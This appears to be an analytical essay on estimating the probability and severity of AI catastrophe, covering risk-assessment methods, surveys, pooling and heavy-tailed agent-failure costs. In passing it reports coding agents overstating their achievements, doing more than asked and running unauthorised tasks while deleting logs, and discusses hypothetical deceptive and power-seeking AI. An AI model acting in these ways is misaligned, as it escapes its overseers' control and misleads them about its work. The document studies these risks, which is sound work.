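SaferAI's method takes so much work that it can cover only a few scenarios. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of dangers in less detail. Assessors work through a long list of an AI system's capabilities, areas of knowledge and means of acting on the world, and consider how each could lead to harm.

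The assessors put each scenario in one of nine likelihood bands, based on orders of magnitude, rather than estimating an exact probability. The highest band is for odds between 1:1 and 1:10, and the lowest is for odds below one in a trillion. They also choose one of six severity levels, and a table converts the two choices into a risk level from 0 to 9. For complicated scenarios, they can multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse leads to harm.

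Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a precise probability for an unprecedented event gives a false impression of accuracy. This is a good reason to use bands, but an estimate can fall near the edge of a band, and its uncertainty can be wider than the band. In the worked example, 20 attempts a year with a 0.5% chance of success each give a 9.5% chance of at least one success. Those odds, about 1:9.5, are only just inside the top band. When the ranges on the three parameters are included, the 90% interval for that chance is 1.5% to 49%, so a lower band would also be reasonable. Assessors could solve this by reporting every band the interval overlaps.

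When members of a team still disagree after comparing their reasons, the method keeps the highest estimate, to avoid understating the risk. The result therefore depends on the size of the team. If each assessor has an independent 20% chance of settling on a band that is too high, the highest of five estimates will be too high 67% of the time.

The summary rating for a group of scenarios also uses the worst one, but here this can understate the total risk. If ten independent scenarios each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is nearly 10%, but the group gets the same rating as a single scenario. A separate table counts the scenarios at each level of likelihood and severity, which is more useful to a reader who cares about the total.

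### What could show that the estimates are right

Waiting to see whether catastrophes happen would tell us very little about how likely they are. If the yearly chance of a major epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of having none in 20 years is 94%. If the yearly chance is 1.5%, the chance of having none is still 74%. Twenty years without a major epidemic would therefore favour the lower estimate by only about 1.3 to 1.

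Researchers can check the reviewing process more quickly. Murray and colleagues replaced three of the twelve probabilities in a cyberattack scenario, and the reasons given for them, with false ones. One of their expert reviewers questioned all three. But the reviewer knew that some numbers might be false, and the changes were large, such as 90% becoming 25%. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a review catches large errors, but it provides little evidence about smaller ones. Agreement between groups of estimators is no better as proof, since the groups could all be wrong in the same way.

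A stronger test is to predict the result of an experiment. In a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some had only the internet, and the others also had the AI models of mid-2025. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and forecasters what share of each group would complete all three core tasks, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

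| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, and virologists did worst, but this ranking is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists. It is clearer that the forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. If the novices were split evenly between the two groups, about four of those with AI succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 13% for the true success rate. That interval excludes the median forecast of 27% but still allows for a real benefit from AI, since a true rate of 10% would be 1.5 times the result for the internet alone.

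Together with the earlier survey, this suggests that experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written virology test, but overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Someone who corrected only the first error would overestimate the risk.

The trial changed forecasters' estimates of catastrophe only slightly. Among those who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change was sensible because the definition included laboratory accidents and the trial tested neither skilled attackers nor later models. The forecasters also indicated that their median estimate would roughly double if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

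Similar checks are possible in cybersecurity, where attacks are common enough to count. SaferAI hopes to register predictions before trials of how much AI helps attackers. One of its models already predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks that combine data theft with encryption, enough for the firms that track such groups to notice. If the increase doesn't appear, something in the model is wrong. An increase would be weaker evidence that the model is right, because AI, defences and criminals' tactics all change at once, so it could have other causes.

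## Estimating how large the harm could be

Even an exact probability of catastrophe wouldn't show how bad the catastrophe would be. In the biosecurity survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. At that probability, the expected toll would be 330 deaths a year if every such epidemic killed 110,000 people, and 300,000 deaths a year if every one killed 100 million.

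An estimate of severity needs a range of outcomes with their own probabilities, rather than one typical case, because the least likely outcomes may matter most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an epidemic of this kind has a 90% chance of killing 200,000 people, a 9% chance of killing 2 million and a 1% chance of killing 100 million. The most likely toll is 200,000, but the average is 1.36 million, and the 1% case contributes nearly three quarters of that average. If the worst case had a 2% chance instead, the average would rise by about a million deaths.

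### Where "catastrophic" begins

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) sets a low threshold for harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. An earlier draft set the number of people at 100, according to a California Assembly analysis.

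The harm must also come from a single incident of a listed kind. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists three kinds: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. Ten separate cyberattacks that each did $200 million of damage would not meet the definition, even though the damage would total $2 billion.

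Expert surveys often ask about much larger events. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 exercise in which specialists and skilled forecasters debated long-term dangers, defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

| Source | Where the line falls |
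|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident |
| OpenAI's framework ("severe harm") | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| Biosecurity survey | More than 100,000 deaths |
| 2022 forecasting tournament | About 800 million deaths within five years |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, with no figure |
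| 2023 survey of AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |

The tournament's threshold is about 16 million times the casualty threshold in SB 53. An attack that killed 500 people would count as a catastrophe under California's law, but it would fall below OpenAI's threshold for deaths and wouldn't count in any of the three surveys.

There are good reasons to set different thresholds for harm. A law that makes companies report dangers should set its threshold well below the level at which society might collapse. OpenAI deliberately chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and says its other safety work deals with many lesser harms.

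### The chance of harm above each level

An exceedance curve shows the chance that harm will exceed each possible level within a stated period, so the analyst does not have to choose a single threshold. Insurers use these curves for hurricanes and earthquakes. To produce one for AI, an analyst can run a Monte Carlo simulation that includes individual attacks and calculate the share of simulated years in which the damage exceeds each level.

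Suppose an analyst's curve for deaths from AI misuse next year gives these chances:

- more than 50 deaths: 2%
- more than 2,000 deaths: 0.3%
- more than 100,000 deaths: 0.05%
- more than 800 million deaths: 0.001%

This analyst could honestly give the chance of catastrophe as 2% or 0.001%, depending on how much harm counts as a catastrophe, so two people who publish those figures may not disagree. The curve also makes inconsistent estimates easier to spot, because it can never rise as the harm increases. Any event that kills more than 100,000 people also kills more than 50, so a death toll above 100,000 can't be more likely than one above 50.

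The area under the curve is the expected harm:

expected harm = ∫ P(harm > x) dx, from x = 0 upwards

Curves with very different shapes can have the same area. In an invented example, risk A is a 50% chance each year of a wave of AI-assisted fraud that costs $200 million, and risk B is a 0.01% chance each year of an attack that costs $1 trillion.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing more than $100 million in a year | 50% | 0.01% |
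| Chance of losing more than $1 billion in a year | 0% | 0.01% |
| Chance of losing more than $500 billion in a year | 0% | 0.01% |
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $100 million |

Over 20 years, risk A would probably cost around $2 billion, which banks could plan for. Risk B has a 99.8% chance of costing nothing in that time and a 0.2% chance of causing an economic disaster. A few years of records would show whether the estimated frequency of risk A is about right, but they would show very little about risk B, as with major epidemics. If the true chance of risk B is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is ten times as large as estimated.

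Banks budget for the losses they expect and hold capital to survive much larger ones. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI agents. In its worked example, the loss at the 99.9% point, which is exceeded one time in a thousand, is 210 times the expected loss. The paper adds that for irreversible harm there is no buffer, "only prevention". But even the 99.9% point can mislead. It is zero for risk B, because the attack is rarer than one in a thousand, so it can't replace the curve either.

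Expected values are still useful when the outcomes being compared are equally severe. For example, Anthropic reasons that if sabotage raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half, its expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophe itself. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction from AI by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is a fair argument for trying, but the figure needs more care because the work would either prevent the deaths of more than eight billion people or prevent no extinction at all. The figure also depends on the guess of 0.1 points, and if that guess is a hundred times too high, the expected number falls to about 80,000.

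### Heavy tails in coding agents' mistakes

How much the extreme cases matter depends on how quickly the curve falls. Here are two standard shapes:

exponential: P(harm > x) = e^(−x/μ)

Pareto: P(harm > x) = (m/x)^α, for x above m

In the exponential distribution, μ is the average harm. If μ is $100, a loss of at least $2,000 is about 22,000 times rarer than a loss of at least $1,000. In the Pareto distribution, m is the smallest harm and α sets how quickly larger harms become less likely. If α is 1.5, a loss of at least $2,000 is only about 2.8 times rarer than a loss of at least $1,000, and the same ratio holds between $2 billion and $1 billion or any other doubling above m. The Pareto has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large events make up much of the total harm.

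*Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk* (Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke, 2026) analysed 25,400 sessions of coding agents and estimated the dollar cost of the agents' mistakes. The December study came from Apollo Research, which investigates AI systems that deceive or misbehave. According to a Meetup notice for a talk by Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, the mistakes Apollo finds in such records include dangerous commands, leaked data and insecure code, as well as quieter failures such as doing more than the user asked or overstating what the agent had achieved.

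The most costly 10% of sessions accounted for 57% of the estimated cost, and the most costly 1% for 20%. If costs followed an exponential distribution, those shares would be about 33% and 6%. The total is therefore sensitive to errors in pricing a few sessions. If the true costs of the top 1% were half of Apollo's estimates, the total would fall by a tenth.

The Pareto distribution and a cutoff Pareto both described the data much better than the exponential. The cutoff Pareto follows the Pareto up to a certain size and then falls much faster, so the two differ little within the range of the data but greatly beyond it. In 254 million sessions, 10,000 times as many as in the data, the most expensive session would typically cost about $10,000 under the cutoff Pareto and about $760,000 under the Pareto.

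The gap is so wide because the largest event grows at different rates under the two tails as the number of events increases. Under a Pareto, the largest of n events grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/α), so with an α of 1.5, having 10,000 times as many events makes the largest about 460 times as big. Under an exponential, the same increase, from 25,400 events to 254 million, only about doubles the largest event. Under a Pareto with a cutoff, the largest event grows as it would under a plain Pareto until it reaches the cutoff, and then more like it would under an exponential. The evidence on whether there is a cutoff, and where, comes from the very top of the sample, and the costliest 0.1% of these sessions includes only about 25.

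One large case from elsewhere gives a reason to doubt a cutoff near $10,000, but it does little to support the Pareto. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, reports that a coding agent started 826 unauthorised tasks from a single prompt and used an estimated $78,000 of computing before anyone noticed. That is nearly eight times the cutoff Pareto's typical worst session. However, the report comes from a minor outlet, the agent ran on an early test version of its software, and nobody knows how many sessions worldwide never made the news.

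### When misbehaviour becomes rarer but harm grows

Developers often report that a new model misbehaves less often than the last. If a few severe incidents cause most of the harm, this is weak evidence that the model is safer. Here is an invented comparison:

| Per million sessions | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Minor failures, at $20 each | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Severe failures, at $200,000 each | 1 | 3 |
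| Total harm | $400,000 | $700,000 |

The new model fails half as often but does 75% more harm. A test of 10,000 sessions would clearly show the drop in minor failures, from about 100 to 50. But it would have only a 1% chance of catching a severe failure in the old model and a 3% chance in the new one, so the developer would almost certainly miss the increase in severe failures. Growth in use can also raise total harm even as failures become less frequent. If the rate of every kind of failure halves while people run ten times as many sessions, total harm rises fivefold.

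Scheurer and colleagues think something like this may be happening. Evaluations and training mostly target common failures that do little harm, and 2026 brought the most serious misalignment incidents so far, even as developers reported lower rates of misbehaviour. This fits their argument but doesn't show that total harm rose, since nobody has added it up. Apollo also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it offers a monitoring product for coding agents. The arithmetic holds regardless. Developers could respond by publishing how often failures exceed each of several levels of harm, which would give an exceedance curve for misbehaviour.

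Ordinary testing takes too many runs to measure the rare end of that curve, but *importance sampling* needs fewer. Researchers make an unsafe version of the model that produces harmful outputs more often, then give each output a weight to correct for the change. If the unsafe version produces a harmful output one time in 10 and the original one time in 10,000, then 500 samples from the unsafe version contain about 50 harmful outputs, and each gets a weight of roughly one thousandth. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports estimates of probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

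The method can fail if the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of failure that the original does produce. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the weights in the estimate can then become enormous and make it unstable. The method also measures only how often a harmful output occurs, so someone still has to estimate how much damage the output would do.

### Extrapolating beyond observed events

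Apollo's data are good evidence that averages and failure rates miss much of the cost of agents' mistakes, but they provide very little evidence about catastrophes. Even the $760,000 session would do less than a thousandth of the $1 billion in damage in SB 53's definition. Extending the Pareto distribution to $1 billion would imply one such session in about 12 trillion if α is 1.5, or one in about 440 trillion if α is 2. Neither figure is reliable, because the calculation assumes that a billion-dollar disaster is an ordinary coding mistake on a larger scale.

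One objection to heavy-tailed extrapolation is that real losses have a maximum. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* considers an insurer whose theoretical expected loss is infinite, as it would be under a Pareto distribution with an α of 1 or less. The most the insurer can actually lose is the value of every building it covers, say $10 billion. This cap makes the expected loss finite, but still 300 times the figure for more ordinary events. A cap is more reassuring for an agent that can reach only one small company's files than for a danger that could affect everyone alive.

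Past sessions are also a poor guide if conditions change. Hilton (2025), of the Alignment Research Center, points out in *Low probability estimation* that a failure too rare to find by random sampling can become much more likely in new circumstances. Hilton's example is a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A curve fitted to earlier sessions would miss that failure, with or without a cutoff.

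Looking at sessions one by one also leaves out failures that happen together. Copies of one model share weaknesses, so an attacker who finds a way to manipulate one copy may be able to manipulate thousands. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* gives a hypothetical worked example in which an adversary triggers 3% of all episodes but 98% of the worst 1%. The example shows how the largest losses can have a different cause from the everyday ones.

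Researchers disagree about whether rare misbehaviour is the main source of the most extreme risk. Rohan Subramani argues in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026) that misaligned AI would pose an existential risk of more than 10% even if developers built only models that behave reasonably on the vast majority of inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt replies that most of the risk comes from AI that consistently has large-scale unintended goals, though rare misbehaviour could make that outcome more likely. If Cotton-Barratt is right, the costs of today's coding mistakes are mostly evidence about a different danger, and fitting the tail of their distribution more accurately would do little to narrow the uncertainty about catastrophe.

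## Asking experts and forecasters for the probability of catastrophe

The biosecurity survey asked people directly for the probability of one kind of disaster. Other surveys ask for the probability of AI catastrophe in general, and the answers range from a fraction of 1% to more than 20%. Much of that range comes from the surveys asking different people different questions.

### The main surveys

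The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a group of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the round of 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, over 800 million people, within five years. They also gave estimates for two hypothetical scenarios: a slow one, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

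In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that the dashboard takes the median answer of four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The models answered a question similar to the panel's.

| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
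|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The AI models' median for 2050 is three times the experts', but the models' estimates differed widely. Opus 5 gave 1.5%, which is below the experts' median, and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The four estimates also aren't independent, since two companies made all the models, and their training text probably overlaps heavily and includes earlier surveys. The dashboard's main advantage is that the models can answer hundreds of questions and answer them again whenever there is news.

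A third source, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), gives much higher figures. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries. Experts rated only the areas of risk they said they knew, so each of the 24 areas was rated by between 34 and 163 people.

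The research group MIT FutureTech has published a survey question in which experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years if organisations and governments added no new AI-specific safeguards. The highest level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, losses of $100 billion or more, and harms that can't be measured in money, such as a total surveillance state.

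The experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 areas. The highest were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts assumed pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards, both fell to about 12%, but every area stayed at 5% or more.

If the 18 areas were independent, a 10% chance in each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way, because they never asked for a combined probability and catastrophes in different areas are probably correlated. The areas also overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon would fit under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

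Two older surveys are now mostly of historical interest. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. According to Hadshar, who summarised its AI results with the institute, the median superforecaster gave an AI catastrophe on LEAP's scale a 0.01% chance by 2030 and a 2.13% chance by 2100. Superforecasters gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.38% chance, and AI experts gave it 3%. In 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues answered the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

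### What people at AI companies have said

Leaders of AI companies have given some of the best-known figures. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists about 20% from Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any such number a wild guess but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic said publicly that there was a "non-zero" chance of AI killing off humanity in the next decade, which could mean one in a million or one in two.

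These figures usually come without a defined event or an end date. Scribner describes Amodei's 25%, reported in September 2025, as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome", while the Forecasting Research Institute describes it as the chance of human extinction within a few decades. The figures are decent evidence that some people building AI regard the danger as serious, but they aren't comparable with LEAP's 2%.

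### How much of the spread comes from the question

The effect of each choice is easiest to see where most other things stay the same:

| What changes | Higher figure | Lower figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the event (LEAP experts, by 2050) | 62% for at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2% for the death of over 10% of humanity | 31 |
| Period (LEAP experts, AI catastrophe) | 5% by 2100 | 0.3% by 2030 | 17 |
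| Assumed AI progress (LEAP experts, AI catastrophe by 2030) | 1% if rapid | 0.08% if slow | 13 |
| Who answers (2022 tournament, AI extinction by 2100) | 3% from AI experts | 0.38% from superforecasters | 8 |

The same panel gave both figures in each of the first three rows, so those ratios owe nothing to disagreement between groups.

The gap between LEAP and the Delphi study is harder to explain. The Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths is far lower than LEAP's 800 million, so its probabilities should be higher. But that doesn't explain the whole gap. LEAP also asked about a smaller event, with a death threshold even lower than the Delphi study's and the same monetary threshold, and its panel gave that event no more than a 25% chance by 2031 from all AI causes. The Delphi experts gave about 21% to weapons and cyberattacks alone. Part of the remaining gap may come from harms that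 only the Delphi study counted, such as the collapse of democracy.

Part of it is probably due to who participated. The Delphi team invited 826 experts, either directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them finished the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may worry about AI more than most experts do, particularly about their own specialities.

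Who responds to a survey can greatly affect its result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who went to a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the event, their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development was 70%. That figure mainly reflects the kind of person who attends such an event, and perhaps how persuasive the event was.

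The 2022 tournament had a milder version of the same problem. About 42% of its experts, but only 9% of its superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI catastrophe is common. Experts also dropped out more often than superforecasters (51% against 19%), and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in catastrophic risks.

Selection and definitions don't fully explain why estimates differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. A concerned group and a sceptical group estimated the probability of the same event, an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The concerned group gave 20% and the sceptical group 0.12%. This 170-fold gap shows that a shared definition doesn't remove disagreement, but it can't show how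 common such disagreement is, because the participants were chosen for it.

Participants in the 2022 tournament had months to argue about AI risk and could earn money by persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the disagreement about AI is therefore probably about how fragile civilisation is, and more facts about AI models wouldn't settle that.

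A median also leaves out how unsure each person is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in LEAP's earlier forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### How the answer format changes small probabilities

In an experiment on answer format from the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction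 caused by AI.

The first of those changes is a factor of 750,000, far larger than any ratio in the table above. The follow-up changed both the scale and the examples, so we can't tell from it which mattered more. Respondents may treat 1% as the smallest respectable answer when asked for a percentage, or they may want to give a number that sounds rarer than lightning after reading about it. Either way, the survey can't simply have recorded a stable probability that these respondents already had in mind.

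One of the institute's staff, commenting on the announcement, thought the format probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an estimate by a factor of 750. The participants also had another anchor, because their briefing on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%.

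The Delphi study's five-level scale may have raised its estimates of the probability of catastrophe. An expert with no idea how severe the harm will be might spread 100 points evenly over the levels, which puts 20% on catastrophe without any argument for that figure. Most areas averaged less than 20%, so not all the experts did this, but even a partial shift towards an even split would greatly inflate a small probability. An expert who believes the probability is 1%, but whose answer lies a quarter of the way from there to 20%, would report nearly 6%. Researchers could measure the effect by giving half of a panel the five levels and asking the other half only for the probability of catastrophe.

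*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people may misread the "1 in X" format, taking a 1-in-700 chance to be larger than a 1-in-500 chance because 700 is the larger number. It recommends giving the same figure in more than one format. A survey could do this by showing respondents who answer 0.1% that this means "1 in 1,000" and asking whether it still looks right.

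### Combining several estimates into one

Suppose three experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 25%. There are at least three reasonable ways to combine their answers.

The median is the middle answer, 1%. The arithmetic mean is (0.1 + 1 + 25) / 3, or 8.7%. The third method works with odds, p / (1 − p), which are 1/999, 1/99 and 1/3 here. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product:

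pooled odds = (1/999 × 1/99 × 1/3)^(1/3) ≈ 1/66.7

Odds of 1 to 66.7 equal a probability of about 1.5%. The next table shows what happens when one expert gives a more extreme answer.

| Three estimates | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 25% | 1% | 8.7% | 1.5% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 90% | 1% | 30% | 4.3% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 25% | 1% | 8.7% | 0.15% |

The median stays the same however extreme the highest and lowest answers are. That is sensible if those answers come from carelessness or misunderstanding, but it loses information if the person who says 25% has noticed something the others missed.

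The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the three experts is right and each is equally likely to be right. There is then a one-in-three chance that the probability is 25%, which alone contributes 8.3 of the mean's 8.7 percentage points. The mean barely changes when the lowest answer falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, but a single reckless high answer can account for most of it.

The geometric mean of odds assumes that each expert sees the same underlying odds with some error, and that guessing ten times too high is as likely as guessing ten times too low. Conveniently, if all three experts learn something that doubles their odds, the pooled odds double too. Its weakness is that one answer of exactly zero makes the pooled estimate zero, and some participants in the 2022 tournament did answer zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament,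 leaves zeros out of its pooled figures, which makes the calculation possible but excludes the most sceptical participants.

All three methods average opinions instead of adding up the evidence behind them. If three people start from the same estimate and each finds a different, independent reason to lower it, the combined estimate should be lower than any of theirs. None of these methods can produce such an estimate.

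For weighing precautions, the arithmetic mean is usually the best starting point, because expected harm is proportional to probability and an expert who might be right should get full weight. Someone should first check the highest answers for mistakes. Publishing the individual answers is better still, because readers can then pool them as they like. The choice of method also affects comparisons between surveys, since LEAP and the AI dashboard report medians while the Delphi study reports means. In the three-expert example, choosing the mean over the median makes a nearly ninefold difference.

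### Whether a good short-range record helps

Superforecasters earned their name by accurately forecasting events up to about two years away, many of them in geopolitics. The 2022 tournament included short-range questions partly to test whether accuracy on them shows whose estimate of catastrophe to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to have known answers.

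Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. On three AI benchmarks and the date of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts an 8.6% chance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier forecasting experiment by Jacob Steinhardt in which both groups also underestimated progress on benchmarks. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the experiment's second year, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

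This seems to favour the experts, who also gave higher estimates of AI risk, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, while the real price was $7.50.

Across individual participants in the tournament, the correlation between short-range forecasting accuracy and estimates of long-term extinction risk was close to zero. The participants' track records therefore give no reason to prefer either estimate, 0.38% or 3%, over the other.

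Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction when they assumed that AI with roughly human-level general ability, or with a comparable effect on the world, would arrive by 2070. If they expected such AI too late, as their benchmark forecasts suggest, their own reasoning implies a probability higher than the 0.38% they gave.

The outcomes of questions about 2100 won't be known in time to award prizes, so the tournament rewarded people for predicting how other participants would answer its long-range questions. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source than other participants did. They may have better judgment in general, but the scoring measured how well they knew the group's views, and the whole group could be wrong.

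### Telling 0.1% from 1%

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Checking this takes a few dozen questions at 30%, but many more at very low probabilities.

Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of independent events a probability of 0.1% and another gives each 1%. Each event that fails to happen shifts the evidence towards the first forecaster by a factor of 0.999 / 0.99, or 1.009. If all 38 of the tournament's resolved questions had been of this kind, and none of the events had happened, the evidence would favour the first forecaster by only 1.4 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 330 questions without any of the events happening. One event along the way would favour the second forecaster by 10 to 1 and undo most of that.

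Ordinary scoring barely separates a forecast of 0.1% from one of 1%. The Brier score, a common measure, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001. On one everyday question where the event does happen, saying 30% instead of 40% worsens the score by 0.13, about 1,300 times the difference between those two scores. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record and still be wrong by a factor of ten about every rare event.

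The same problem limits trust in the AI forecasters. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, which the institute offers as some basis for believing that AI forecasting may now be the best available. This result is a good reason to use the models for ordinary questions. For catastrophes, it shows only that the models have caught up with superforecasters, whose accuracy on such questions nobody has been able to measure either.

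Asking about more common harms would help somewhat, because those forecasts can be checked. LEAP's experts also forecast the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The actual figure will soon show whether the panel is roughly right about an everyday harm, but it would take a separate argument to conclude that the panel is also right about the deaths of 800 million people.

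Like questions about major epidemics, the catastrophe question itself will provide almost no feedback on forecasters' accuracy. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists slow feedback on accuracy among the main obstacles to useful forecasts of existential risk. If no AI catastrophe occurs by the end of 2030, that will favour a forecaster who gave a probability of 0.3% over one who gave 10% by a factor of only 1.1.

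## Showing how little is known behind a probability

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) estimates about a 5% chance of one kind of AI catastrophe by 2070, in which AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. The figure is the product of six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
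|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
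| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was not confident in these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to over 10%. The first step also looks far more certain now than it did when he wrote the report in 2021. Setting it to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives 7.9%.

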